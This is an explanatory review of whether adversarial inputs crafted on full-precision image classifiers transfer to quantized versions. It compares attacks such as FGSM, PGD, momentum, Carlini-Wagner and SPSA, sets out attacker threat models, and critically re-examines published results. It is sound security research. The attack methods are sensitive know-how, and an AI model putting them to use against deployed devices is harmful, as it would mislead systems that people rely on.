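# Transfer of adversarial inputs between quantized models, and attacks without access to the target

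## Quantized models, adversarial inputs and the attacker's knowledge

Quantization means storing a neural network's numbers, and doing arithmetic on them, with fewer bits than the network used in training. An adversarial input is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a model mishandles it. Attackers often cannot see the model they want to harm. For example, a phone maker may take a public network, quantize it and ship the result inside a locked device. An attacker who has only the public network can craft an input on it and hope that the input also works on the shipped model. When it does, researchers say that the input transfers. How often this happens depends on how much quantization changed the model and how much the attacker knew about the shipped version.

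### Why engineers quantize models

Networks usually train with 16 or 32 bits per number. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) reports that going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for those numbers by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. It lists phones, smart glasses, home appliances, drones and self-driving cars among the places where networks now run. Microcontrollers have even less memory and power. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that have a few hundred kilobytes of memory and run on milliwatts of power, where one multiply-and-add in 8-bit integers takes about a twentieth of the energy of the same step in 32-bit floating point.

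Language models are now quantized too. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) compares 4-bit and 8-bit versions of four models on ordinary processors. The 4-bit versions ran 46–54% faster, and their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, worsened by less than half a point. The gains depend on the format and the hardware. On a flagship phone, *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) found that one 4-bit format reliably lowered peak memory use but did not meaningfully improve energy use or speed.

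A quantized network mostly behaves like the original on ordinary inputs. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) reports results for classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The full-precision network labelled 89% of the test images correctly, and versions with 2, 3 or 4 bits labelled 87–88% correctly. Only the 1-bit version was much less accurate, at 79%.

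### The rounding rule

Much of the research on transfer between precisions uses one rounding rule, which comes from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*. For a number x between 0 and 1 and a bitwidth of n,

Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1)·x) / (2ⁿ − 1).

The rule stretches x onto a scale from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and shrinks the result back. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible outputs, evenly spaced. Take x = 0.62:

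| Bits | Possible outputs | (2ⁿ − 1) × 0.62 | Rounded | Q(0.62, n) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.86 | 2 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 16 | 9.3 | 9 | 9/15 = 0.600 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 256 | 158.1 | 158 | 158/255 ≈ 0.620 | 0.0004 |

If an attacker pushes the value from 0.62 to 0.65, the 2-bit output stays at 2/3. Bernhard and colleagues call this loss of the push quantization shift. At 4 bits, the output rises from 0.600 to 0.667, so quantization more than doubles the push.

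Weights can be negative or larger than 1, so DoReFa-Net scales them to between 0 and 1, rounds them, and rescales the result to between −1 and 1. The general scheme in Nagel and colleagues instead divides x by a step size s, rounds, adds a whole-number offset z, and clips any result outside the integer range. A larger s covers a wider range, so it clips fewer values, but it rounds more coarsely. Two 8-bit models can therefore round the same number to different values.

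### Kinds of quantization

A network's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the intermediate results it computes for each input. Weight-only quantization rounds the weights and leaves the activations at higher precision, whereas full quantization rounds both. Papers often abbreviate the choice, writing W4A4 for 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations. The choice matters for attacks because an adversarial change to the input passes through the network as a change in its activations. Rounding the weights alters the numbers that multiply this change, but only activation quantization rounds the change itself, layer after layer.

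Engineers can quantize a network after training or during it. Post-training quantization rounds a finished network using little or no data. Nagel and colleagues consider this sufficient in most cases at 8 bits, but for lower bitwidths they recommend quantization-aware training, which includes the rounding in the forward pass (the computation from input to output) during training. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the training program keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights and rounds it for each forward pass. It applies every update to the master copy because updates too small to cross a rounding step would otherwise be lost. DoReFa-Net works this way. The choice of method affects how far the quantized weights can be from those of the original network, which an attacker may hold. Rounding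 to the nearest level keeps each unclipped weight within half a step of its original value, but quantization-aware training has no such limit.

Quantizers also differ in when they set their range. Weights do not change after training, so their range can be set once, but activations vary with the input. A static quantizer fixes typical activation ranges in advance by running sample inputs, while a dynamic quantizer measures the range for each input. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) reports that dynamic quantization is often more accurate but requires extra computation at run time, so practitioners mostly chose static quantization. *Quantamination* (2026) reports that the default 8-bit modes of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's library for running language models, still use static quantization, computing activation scales in advance and storing them with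 the model.

Some dynamic methods also choose the precision of a calculation by looking for unusually large activations. *QuantAttack* (Baras, Zolfi and colleagues, 2023) attacks an 8-bit method of this kind. Absolute-maximum quantization, a simpler scheme described in the paper's supplement, shows why the run-time choice matters. It multiplies each value by 127 divided by the largest absolute value present, then rounds. If the largest activation is 2, the steps are about 0.016 wide. If a single activation rises to 10, a dynamic version of the scheme widens every step to about 0.079, while a static version calibrated at 2 keeps its steps at 0.016 and clips the 10 to 2. Because a dynamic quantizer's settings depend partly on the input, an attacker who controls the input can influence them.

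### Why rounding has no useful gradient

Most attacks rely on a gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each pixel changes. Rounding leaves no usable gradient. At 2 bits, every x between 0.5 and about 0.83 produces the same output, 2/3, so the slope there is zero. At the edges of that interval the output jumps, so the slope is undefined. Programs compute the gradient by multiplying the slopes of successive operations, so a single zero slope makes the whole product zero.

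The straight-through estimator gets around this by changing only the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The forward pass rounds as usual, but the backward pass treats the rounding as if its output equalled its input, with a slope of 1. Zhou and colleagues write this as ∂c/∂rᵢ = ∂c/∂rₒ, where rᵢ is the number before rounding, rₒ is the number after it, and c is the error. A common variant, which Song and colleagues give, sets the gradient to zero for values that the quantizer clipped.

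Researchers have proposed many smoother substitutes for the straight-through estimator. In *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) prove that a large class of them trains a network in almost the same way as the straight-through estimator, once the starting weights and learning rate are adjusted. Their proof concerns gradients for the weights, but an attacker needs gradients for the input. The same approximation provides these, with less assurance that they point in the right direction. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead an attacker even though adversarial inputs exist nearby, and Bernhard and colleagues attribute a severe form of it to activation quantization.

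### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with small, intentionally worst-case perturbations that make a model answer wrongly with high confidence. It argues that tiny changes suffice because networks behave almost linearly. A linear unit multiplies each of d input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·d, where m is the average size of a weight. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, a change of 0.01 in each value moves the sum by about 3 when m = 0.1.

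The perturbation budget ε caps the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual measures of size. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. They acknowledge that none matches human perception exactly. Budgets also vary between studies. On CIFAR10, Bernhard and colleagues report one-step attacks with an L∞ size of 0.03, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Shrestha and Großmann (2024), in *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability of adversarial attacks among quantized networks*, used 0.05 to distort images as much as possible while keeping them recognizable. A difference between their results may come from the budget alone.

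An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it aims for one particular wrong label. Both are integrity attacks. An availability attack makes the model use more time, memory or energy, and the attacker may want the answer to stay correct so that nobody notices.

### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes one gradient and takes a single step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), where J is the model's error on input x with correct label y. Every pixel changes by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the error.

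Iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point near x and, after each step, moves the result back inside the budget if it has left it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. The basic iterative method (BIM, or I-FGSM) works the same way as PGD but starts from x itself.

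The momentum iterative method (MIM, or MI-FGSM) keeps a running direction gₜ from step to step to avoid poor local optima that exist only in the model used to craft the input. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) updates the direction as gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓJ/‖∇ₓJ‖₁, where μ sets how much of the previous direction is kept, and then steps along the sign of gₜ₊₁. In the paper's results, a high success rate on one model did not guarantee a high rate on another. With inputs crafted on the image classifier Inception v3, I-FGSM fooled that network 100% of the time but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. The rates were 72.3% and 28.2% for FGSM, and 100% and 48.8% for MIM.

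The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, instead of working within a fixed limit on the size of the change. It works on the logits, the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Its confidence setting κ is the lead a wrong class must have over the correct one, beyond which the search gains nothing from a larger lead. With κ = 0, a tie is enough. Shrestha and Großmann note that a higher κ makes transfer more likely but the distortion more visible.

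A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to many images. The algorithm that builds it goes through a set of images and adjusts the pattern until it fools the model on a preset number of them. Shrestha and Großmann used FGSM for the adjustments.

### Source, target and transfer

The source model, also called the surrogate or substitute, is the one on which the attacker crafts the input. The target model is the one the attacker wants to harm. An input transfers when it also harms a target that differs from the source, and a held-out target is one the attacker did not use to craft the input. Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to different models learning similar decision boundaries around the same data point. For quantized models, Shrestha and Großmann describe how an attacker may use a public base model against private devices, or extract a compressed model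 from a device and use it against the better-protected original.

Studies measure an attack's success by either adversarial accuracy, the share of adversarial inputs that the target still classifies correctly, or attack success rate, the share that fool the target. A stronger attack lowers adversarial accuracy and raises the attack success rate.

An attack's success rate equals 100% minus the adversarial accuracy only if the target classified all the clean inputs correctly. Shrestha and Großmann ensured this by using only images that both source and target got right. Bernhard and colleagues used the unfiltered test set. Their full-precision CIFAR10 network had an adversarial accuracy of 12% under FGSM, which looks like a success rate of 88%, but about 11 of those 88 points are mistakes that the network made without any attack. Baras and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the model's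 own prediction on the clean image as the correct answer.

### What the attacker knows

Five situations recur in the literature.

- With full access, the attacker has the target's architecture, weights and quantizer and can compute gradients on the target itself. This is the "white-box" setting.
- With a candidate list, the attacker knows a short list of models or quantizers that includes the target's, and can craft one input against all of them.
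- With queries that return scores, the attacker submits inputs and reads the probability of each class. The ZOO attack estimates a gradient this way: it nudges one pixel up and down by a small amount h and divides the difference in the output by 2h. SPSA, a related attack, perturbs all pixels at once, which copes better with noisy outputs.
- With queries that return labels, the attacker learns only the model's final answer. The Boundary Attack starts from a random image that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the clean image, checking at each step that the answer is still wrong.
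- With no contact, the attacker never queries the target before the attack and has to craft the input entirely on source models.

An attacker may have both a candidate list, which is prior knowledge, and the ability to query the target, which is a form of contact, so these cases do not form a single scale. The attacker can also use queries to obtain a source model by training a substitute on the target's answers, though Dong and colleagues thought this took too many queries to be practical for large image datasets. Even an attacker with no contact may know the target's architecture or training data.

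The usual terms obscure these differences. Baras and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean that the attacker has partial knowledge of the set of possible models, in the form of a candidate list. Bernhard and colleagues use it for attackers who can query the target, with degrees that depend on whether the replies contain scores or only labels and on how much training data the attacker has.

The term "black-box" is also imprecise. Bernhard and colleagues define a rigorous black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the model but can query it. Dong and colleagues address the problem of attacking a black-box model without queries, while Baras and colleagues use the term for any perturbation crafted on a surrogate and applied to a different victim. The transfer experiments of Bernhard and colleagues fit none of these definitions, because they assume an attacker who knows the architecture, has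 the same dataset and can read the target's full output scores without limit, but does not know how the device implements the model.

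## Transfer between versions of one network at different precision

Most researchers who tested whether adversarial inputs transfer between versions of one network at different precision reported poor transfer, even though a 4-bit version is almost as accurate as the full-precision one on ordinary photographs. They usually attribute this to two effects of rounding. Quantization shift changes the size of a perturbation inside the network, and gradient misalignment means that source and target are vulnerable in different directions. Gradient masking is often mentioned alongside these effects, but it is a separate problem because it interferes with the attacker's search for a harmful input even when source and target are the same model.

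### Quantization shift

Quantization shift can erase a perturbation inside a network or enlarge it. With 2 bits, an activation can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Suppose an attacker's change to a photograph raises one activation from 0.40 to 0.48. Both values round to 1/3, so the change disappears. If it instead raises an activation from 0.48 to 0.52, the rounded value goes from 1/3 to 2/3, a change about eight times as large as the original.

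Rounding need not weaken a perturbation on average. If a perturbation shifts an activation by δ, less than the gap s between neighbouring output levels, and the starting value is equally likely to lie anywhere between two switching points, the shift crosses a switching point with probability δ/s. A crossing changes the output by s, so the expected change is still δ. Rounding does, however, add noise. At 2 bits, a shift of 0.04 leaves about 88% of activations unchanged and moves the other 12% by 1/3, and an attacker working on another model cannot tell which ones will move. At 8 bits the gap is only 1/255, so the same shift changes the output by 10 or 11 steps and the noise nearly disappears.

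Bernhard and colleagues also apply the term to weights. For example, suppose two inputs have weights of 0.40 and 0.48, and the attacker lowers the first input and raises the second by the same amount ε. The weighted sum rises by 0.08ε in a full-precision source but does not change in a target that rounds both weights to 1/3.

### Gradient misalignment

An attacker who crafts an input on the source follows the source's gradient, and gradient misalignment occurs when the target's gradient points somewhere else. Let a be the gradient of the source's error with respect to the input, and b the gradient of the target's error. Bernhard and colleagues measure how well the two agree by their cosine similarity,

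cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂).

A value of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposed.

For small changes, the cosine is also the fraction of an attack's effect that survives the transfer. A small change δ to the input raises the target's error by about b · δ. Suppose δ may have an L2 length of at most ε. An attacker with full access to the target moves along b, choosing δ = ε·b/‖b‖₂, and the error rises by ε‖b‖₂. An attacker who has only the source moves along a, choosing δ = ε·a/‖a‖₂, and the target's error rises by

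b · δ = ε (a · b)/‖a‖₂ = ε‖b‖₂ · cos(a, b).

The transferred increase is the white-box increase times the cosine. With a cosine of 0.2, the attacker gets a fifth of the white-box effect, or needs five times the budget to match it. If the cosine is negative, the attack makes the target more accurate.

The formula holds only where the gradient is roughly constant, and iterative attacks are designed to move beyond that region. It also assumes an L2 budget. FGSM works under an L∞ budget and uses only the signs of a, so its transfer depends on whether the signs of a and b agree on the pixels where b is large. Small cosines also need to be compared with chance. For a CIFAR10 image, which has 3,072 values, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.1 is small but well above chance.

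### Gradient masking

A direct attack, one crafted on the target itself, involves no transfer at all, and it can still fail on a quantized network that is easy to fool. Bernhard and colleagues show this with ZOO and SPSA, the two attacks that estimate gradients from the model's outputs. They ran both on CIFAR10 networks with rounded weights and activations, and measured the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly:

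| Network | No attack | ZOO | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 88 | 73 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 88 | 76 | 0 |
| 2 bits | 87 | 83 | 0 |
| 1 bit | 79 | 56 | 16 |

Someone who had run only ZOO would have concluded that the 2-bit network was almost immune. SPSA fooled it on every image.

ZOO fails because a small nudge either leaves the rounded values unchanged or makes them jump. If ZOO is applied directly to the 2-bit rounding rule with nudges of 0.001, it estimates a slope of zero at 0.40, because both nudged values round to 1/3. At 0.50 the nudged values round to 1/3 and 2/3, and the estimate is about 167. Neither estimate helps the attacker. SPSA worked with batches of 128 probes, each moving every pixel by 0.01, which smooths out the flat stretches and the jumps. When Bernhard and colleagues rounded only the weights, ZOO and SPSA both reduced CIFAR10 accuracy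 to 0% at every bitwidth, so the masking comes from rounding the activations.

ZOO fooled the 2-bit network on only about 4% of images beyond those the network already got wrong. These images needed very little distortion, an L2 length of 0.13 against 0.72 at full precision. Bernhard and colleagues take this as a sign that ZOO's gradient estimates, where they work, are better than the straight-through estimator's, but these may simply have been the easiest images to attack.

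Gradient-based attacks can fail in the same misleading way. On the fully 1-bit network, BIM left 66% of images correctly classified, while the Carlini-Wagner attack left 11%. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) found that the Square attack, which tries random square patches, left an 8-bit CIFAR10 network with 82% accuracy when run on it directly, but 30% when the attack was run on the full-precision version and the result was transferred. In the same network, about 70% of the estimated input-gradient entries were zero at 32 bits, 73% at 16 bits and 88% at 8 bits.

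A failed direct attack shows only that one search for adversarial inputs failed. In transfer experiments, gradient masking matters most in the source model, because inputs crafted on a model with misleading gradients are weak against every target.

### Low-bit networks trained separately

Shrestha and Großmann cite two earlier studies as evidence that gradient-based attacks transfer poorly between bitwidths. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) examined pruned and quantized networks, and a 2020 study by Matachana, Co and colleagues examined universal perturbations on compressed models. According to Bernhard and colleagues, the 2018 study went no lower than 4 bits and used a restricted set of gradient-based attacks.

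Bernhard and colleagues tested networks with precision as low as 1 bit and included attacks that need no gradient. They used CIFAR10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each dataset, they trained nine networks of the same architecture, with six convolutional and three dense layers: one at full precision, four with weights of 1 to 4 bits, and four with both weights and activations at those bit widths. The first and last layers stayed at full precision. They crafted inputs on each network and tried them on the others. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR10, in percent, for inputs crafted on the full-precision network and tried on networks with quantized weights and activations.

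| Attack | Source itself | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 79 |
| FGSM | 12 | 40 | 40 | 41 | 58 |
| BIM | 7 | 26 | 38 | 32 | 64 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 32 | 41 | 38 | 64 |
| SPSA | 0 | 23 | 38 | 28 | 64 |

The 4-bit network misread about three in four attacked photographs under BIM and SPSA, and a device with that error rate is hardly safe. Bernhard and colleagues call this weak transfer, and it is weak compared with the first column.

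The 1-bit network was an even worse source. BIM inputs crafted on it left the full-precision network at 88% accuracy, against 89% with no attack. Masking explains much of this, since BIM had barely worked on the 1-bit network itself. But the 1-bit network that rounded only its weights was the most effective of the eight quantized sources against the full-precision network under FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and SPSA. BIM inputs from it reduced accuracy to 20%, and Carlini-Wagner inputs reduced it to 14%.

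The Carlini-Wagner results depend on κ, the confidence setting. Bernhard and colleagues tried values of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 and reported the best for each source. With the higher confidence, the average L2 length of successful perturbations rose from 0.58 in the direct attack, where κ = 0, to about 0.82 for transferred inputs. The extra confidence helped on SVHN, where inputs from the full-precision source reduced the accuracy of the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks to 53–55% under BIM and to 23–27% under Carlini-Wagner. Both attacks used the same sources and targets, so much of the apparent robustness to BIM was due to the weakness of BIM itself. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the Carlini-Wagner perturbations had a smaller L2 length than the BIM perturbations but changed some pixels by 0.11, while BIM was limited to 0.03.

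#### Whether rounding is to blame

Bernhard and colleagues attribute the losses to quantization shift and gradient misalignment. They measured the misalignment directly and found that the average cosine similarity between gradients of networks at different bitwidths was close to zero, and closest when one network was fully 1-bit.

If the cosines were near zero, the first-order formula would predict almost no damage, yet in the paper's own transfer tests BIM cut the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to 26%. The formula does not strictly apply to BIM, which takes 100 steps under an L∞ limit, but the result still suggests that an average cosine is a poor guide to how well iterative attacks transfer.

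The evidence for quantization shift is also thin. If rounding the activations destroyed perturbations, networks that round only their weights should be much easier to attack. This was true at 1 bit, where accuracy under BIM attacks from the full-precision source was 28% with only the weights rounded and 64% with the activations rounded too. At 2, 3 and 4 bits there was no consistent difference. Accuracy was 33%, 29% and 27% with only the weights rounded, and 32%, 38% and 26% with both rounded.

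Separate training is a simpler possible explanation. Bernhard and colleagues trained every network separately, so their 4-bit and full-precision networks differed in their learned weights as well as in rounding. They had no second full-precision network for comparison, but Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) tested transfer between full-precision networks in *TREND*. They trained ten copies of each of several image classifiers, changing only the random starting point, and transferred PGD inputs between the copies with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Of the inputs that fooled the source, 90% also fooled another copy of ResNet18. For VGG11, an older design, the rate was 83% with batch normalization and 59% without it.

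In the BIM experiment of Bernhard and colleagues, with a budget of 0.03, the source lost 82 points of accuracy and the 2-, 3- and 4-bit targets lost 55, 50 and 62 points, or 61–76% as much. Bernhard and colleagues attribute this reduction in transfer to precision, but Ravikumar and colleagues found a reduction of about the same size between networks with no quantization. The comparison is rough because the measures and networks differ. The 3-bit network also resisted BIM better than the 2-bit one, by more than the sampling error of about 1.5 points, which is hard to explain if coarser rounding protects a network. Differences between training runs would explain it.

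Bernhard and colleagues assume that the attacker has the target's architecture and training data, and an attacker without them would probably do worse. They also limit their conclusion to attackers who cannot run a query attack such as SPSA on the target. They later used the poor transfer to build a defence in which networks of different precision vote.

### Why some attacks transfer better than others

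Shrestha and Großmann tested whether transfer depends on the choice of attack. They compared FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, universal perturbations, the Boundary Attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which selects individual pixels to change. They used DoReFa-Net to train networks with weights and activations rounded to 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 bits, and also trained full-precision versions. They used ResNet20 for CIFAR10 and a small eight-layer network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They crafted adversarial inputs from 1,000 images at a time, repeated each test three times and averaged the results.

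Universal perturbations transferred better than FGSM perturbations, although Shrestha and Großmann used FGSM to build them. They attribute the difference to size. On MNIST, digits were still recognizable after a universal perturbation with a largest change of 0.6, while FGSM at the same strength ruined them. Shrestha and Großmann could therefore use larger universal perturbations, with limits of 0.6 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR10, compared with 0.25 and 0.05 for FGSM. The result reflects how much distortion each attack can use, and does not show that a universal perturbation transfers better than an FGSM perturbation of the same size.

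Universal perturbations transferred best from the 1-bit ResNet20 and worst from the full-precision one. Bernhard and colleagues found nearly the reverse with FGSM and BIM, where inputs from a fully 1-bit source were almost harmless.

JSMA transferred badly. For each pixel, it calculates how much a change would raise the score of a chosen wrong class and lower the scores of the other classes. It alters the most effective pixel, recalculates, and repeats until the network's answer changes. On CIFAR10 it could alter up to 5% of the pixels, in steps of 0.3. Shrestha and Großmann argue that its ranking of pixels depends on the exact weights and activations of the source. After rounding, the pixels that mattered most in the source may no longer matter much in the target, and JSMA alters too few other pixels to compensate.

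The Boundary Attack also transferred badly, though it fooled its own source almost every time. A likely reason is that it keeps its image right at the edge of the region the source misclassifies, so a target with a slightly different boundary may classify the image correctly. Shrestha and Großmann instead attribute the poor transfer to the attack moving towards the clean image, which they describe as the opposite of the adversarial direction. This explanation is not convincing, because the target receives only the final image, whatever path led there.

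The Carlini-Wagner attack has the same weakness at low confidence. Ravikumar and colleagues found that between full-precision copies of ResNet18, 4% of Carlini-Wagner inputs transferred at confidence κ = 0 and 83% at κ = 30. The average L2 length of the perturbations rose from 0.18 to 0.99, compared with 1.41 for PGD. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the model's answer changes, transferred 6% of the time. Attacks of this kind fail between unquantized networks too, so their failure on a quantized target is not evidence about quantization.

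Shrestha and Großmann stopped at κ = 5 for their Carlini-Wagner attack because higher values made most images unrecognizable. Ravikumar and colleagues reached κ = 30 with moderate distortion, possibly because they allowed 100 steps of gradient descent, compared with Shrestha and Großmann's 25. The extra steps give the attack more chance to shrink the perturbation after finding it.

Their 16-bit ResNet20 classified 84.2% of clean test images correctly, against 89.1% for the full-precision version. A 16-bit scale has 65,536 levels, far too many for rounding alone to lower accuracy by five points. Most of the gap probably comes from the training method, which may also explain any loss of transfer between these two networks.

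### Networks rounded after training

The phone maker rounds a downloaded public network without retraining it from scratch. Costa and Pinto tested a similar case with three small networks meant for microcontrollers. One classified CIFAR10 images, one detected whether a photograph contained a person, and one identified diseases of coffee plants. They trained the networks at full precision, then rounded the weights and activations to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points. The attacker in these experiments has the exact full-precision network from which the target was made, which is more access than Bernhard and colleagues assumed.

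Costa and Pinto crafted inputs on the full-precision parent, rounded the images to the target's input format and fed them to the integer versions. The table shows adversarial accuracy on CIFAR10, in percent, for five of the attacks. The second column is the average change to each of the 3,072 values in an image, calculated from the total distortion Costa and Pinto report.

| Attack | Average change | Full precision | 16-bit | 8-bit |
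|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.0006 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 68.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0010 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepFool | 0.0010 | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0030 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.0044 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |

EAD is a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also keeps the sum of all the changes small. AutoAttack combines four attacks, two of them versions of PGD that adjust their own step size.

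AutoAttack and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner transferred almost perfectly on all three networks, with a largest loss of 5.6 points (last row). When Costa and Pinto retrained the networks on adversarial inputs as a defence, the largest loss for these two attacks grew to 17.2 points. The three attacks that search for the smallest possible perturbation transferred badly, especially to 8 bits.

Costa and Pinto attribute the failures to quantization shift, gradient misalignment and a greater distance between images and the decision boundary in low-precision networks. The second column suggests that in the 8-bit case, the perturbations are lost when the input is rounded. If an 8-bit input divides the range from 0 to 1 into 255 steps, each step is about 0.0039, and a change of less than half a step, about 0.002, usually rounds away before the image reaches the first layer. The average changes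 made by EAD, DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner are well below 0.002, and those made by the two successful attacks are above it. This rounding is a form of quantization shift, but it affects the image itself, and an attacker can avoid it by making the perturbation slightly larger.

Rounding of the image cannot explain the 16-bit results, because a 16-bit step is far smaller than any of these changes. The likely cause is again that the attacks stop at the boundary. If a perturbation ends exactly where the source's answer changes, a tiny shift in the boundary should return about half of the images to the correct side. With DeepFool, the 16-bit network got 46% right, about half of the 88% it got right with no attack. These numbers are also weak evidence that the boundary is farther away in quantized networks, because a transferred input tests the target only at the point where it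 reached the source's boundary.

Costa and Pinto tested PGD at increasing perturbation budgets. On the CIFAR10 and coffee networks, the accuracy curves of the full-precision and 16-bit versions coincided at every budget tested. The 8-bit curve fell in steps, staying flat until the perturbation reached a threshold and then dropping, as one would expect if rounding removes small changes. PGD transferred much better on the person detector than on the other two networks. JSMA reduced the 8-bit CIFAR10 network's accuracy to 34%, a better result than in Shrestha and Großmann's tests, so the poor transfer they found is not a fixed property of the attack.

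Costa and Pinto also converted the integer networks back to floating point and measured the cosine between their gradients and those of the full-precision networks. For the coffee networks, the cosine was 0.99 for both integer versions. For the other two tasks it was 0.00, even at 16 bits, which is hard to believe. A 16-bit copy of a finished network computes almost the same function as the original, so its gradient should be almost the same too. The overlapping PGD curves on CIFAR10 also fit near-identical gradients much better than perpendicular ones. An error in the conversion or the gradient calculation seems more likely than real misalignment.

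### Transfer in one direction but not the other

Transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. Ravikumar and colleagues found this when they rounded the input image, for instance to four levels per colour channel at 2 bits, before passing it to a standard ResNet18. Inputs crafted on the 2-bit version fooled other versions far more easily than inputs from other versions fooled the 2-bit one. Coarse rounding removes small perturbations, so it protects a target. A perturbation crafted on such a model already survives the rounding, which may be why it also fools other versions. The rounding also lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR10, it fell from 93% to 88% with 2-bit images and to 78% with 1-bit images.

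This asymmetry concerns rounded images. When Ravikumar and colleagues rounded weights or activations instead, the pattern varied with the dataset and architecture, and they declined to recommend a bitwidth to attackers or defenders. Bernhard and colleagues did find a large asymmetry between networks of different precision. BIM inputs made on the full-precision network reduced the accuracy of their fully 1-bit network from 79% to 64%, while BIM inputs made on the 1-bit network had almost no effect on the full-precision one.

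Transfer can also be asymmetric without quantization. Ravikumar and colleagues trained full-precision ResNet18 networks with two training algorithms, SGD and Adam. Carlini-Wagner inputs at κ = 30 transferred from SGD networks to Adam networks 88% of the time and in the other direction 15% of the time. With PGD, the rates were 92% and 95%. An asymmetry between two bitwidths may therefore be due more to the training or the attack than to precision.

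### How far weak attacks and small budgets explain the verdict

For 8-bit and 16-bit networks rounded after training, weak attacks and tiny perturbations explain nearly all of the poor transfer. Little of it needs another explanation, since AutoAttack lost fewer than four points on any of the networks Costa and Pinto tested. For networks trained separately at 2 to 4 bits, the losses are real but about as large as those from retraining alone. Low budgets are less of a concern with Shrestha and Großmann's results, because they deliberately used large distortions and still found poor transfer. However, their choice of attacks was weak. They tried no iterative attack with a fixed budget, such as BIM or PGD, and neither they nor Bernhard and colleagues tried the momentum method, which Dong and colleagues designed to improve transfer.

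Results for direct attacks depend on the budget in the same way. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that quantized networks with no special defence could not withstand attacks at the common budget of 8/255. Networks with fewer bits looked more robust only against weaker attacks, and rounding the activations helped more than rounding the weights. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), a companion to the transfer study of Shrestha and Großmann, likewise concludes that attackers can fool quantized networks but need more distortion. Bernhard and colleagues found little evidence of this extra distortion above 1 bit. On CIFAR10, their Carlini-Wagner attack needed distortion with an L2 norm of 0.55 to 0.60 for networks with weights and activations rounded to 2 to 4 bits, and 0.58 at full precision.

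An adversarial patch can change a small area of the image by any amount, so rounding is unlikely to erase its effect. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that patches kept high success rates across bitwidths, including on Swin-S and DeiT-B, two larger image models rounded to 8 bits after training. Patches are easy for a person to see, so this does not show that inconspicuous perturbations transfer as well.

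The most recent test, in *Breaking TinyML* (2026), contradicts the earlier conclusion, though the paper also seems to contradict itself. The attacker queries an 8-bit model running on a real chip and trains a source model to imitate it. Inputs crafted on that source model harmed the 8-bit model and its full-precision counterpart about equally, and their accuracy curves largely overlapped. However, when comparing its attack with others, the paper states that the attack weakens on full-precision models and cites this as proof that the attack exploits something specific to quantized hardware. These two findings are unlikely to both hold for the same inputs. The overlapping curves do agree with Costa and Pinto's results for strong attacks at 8 bits.

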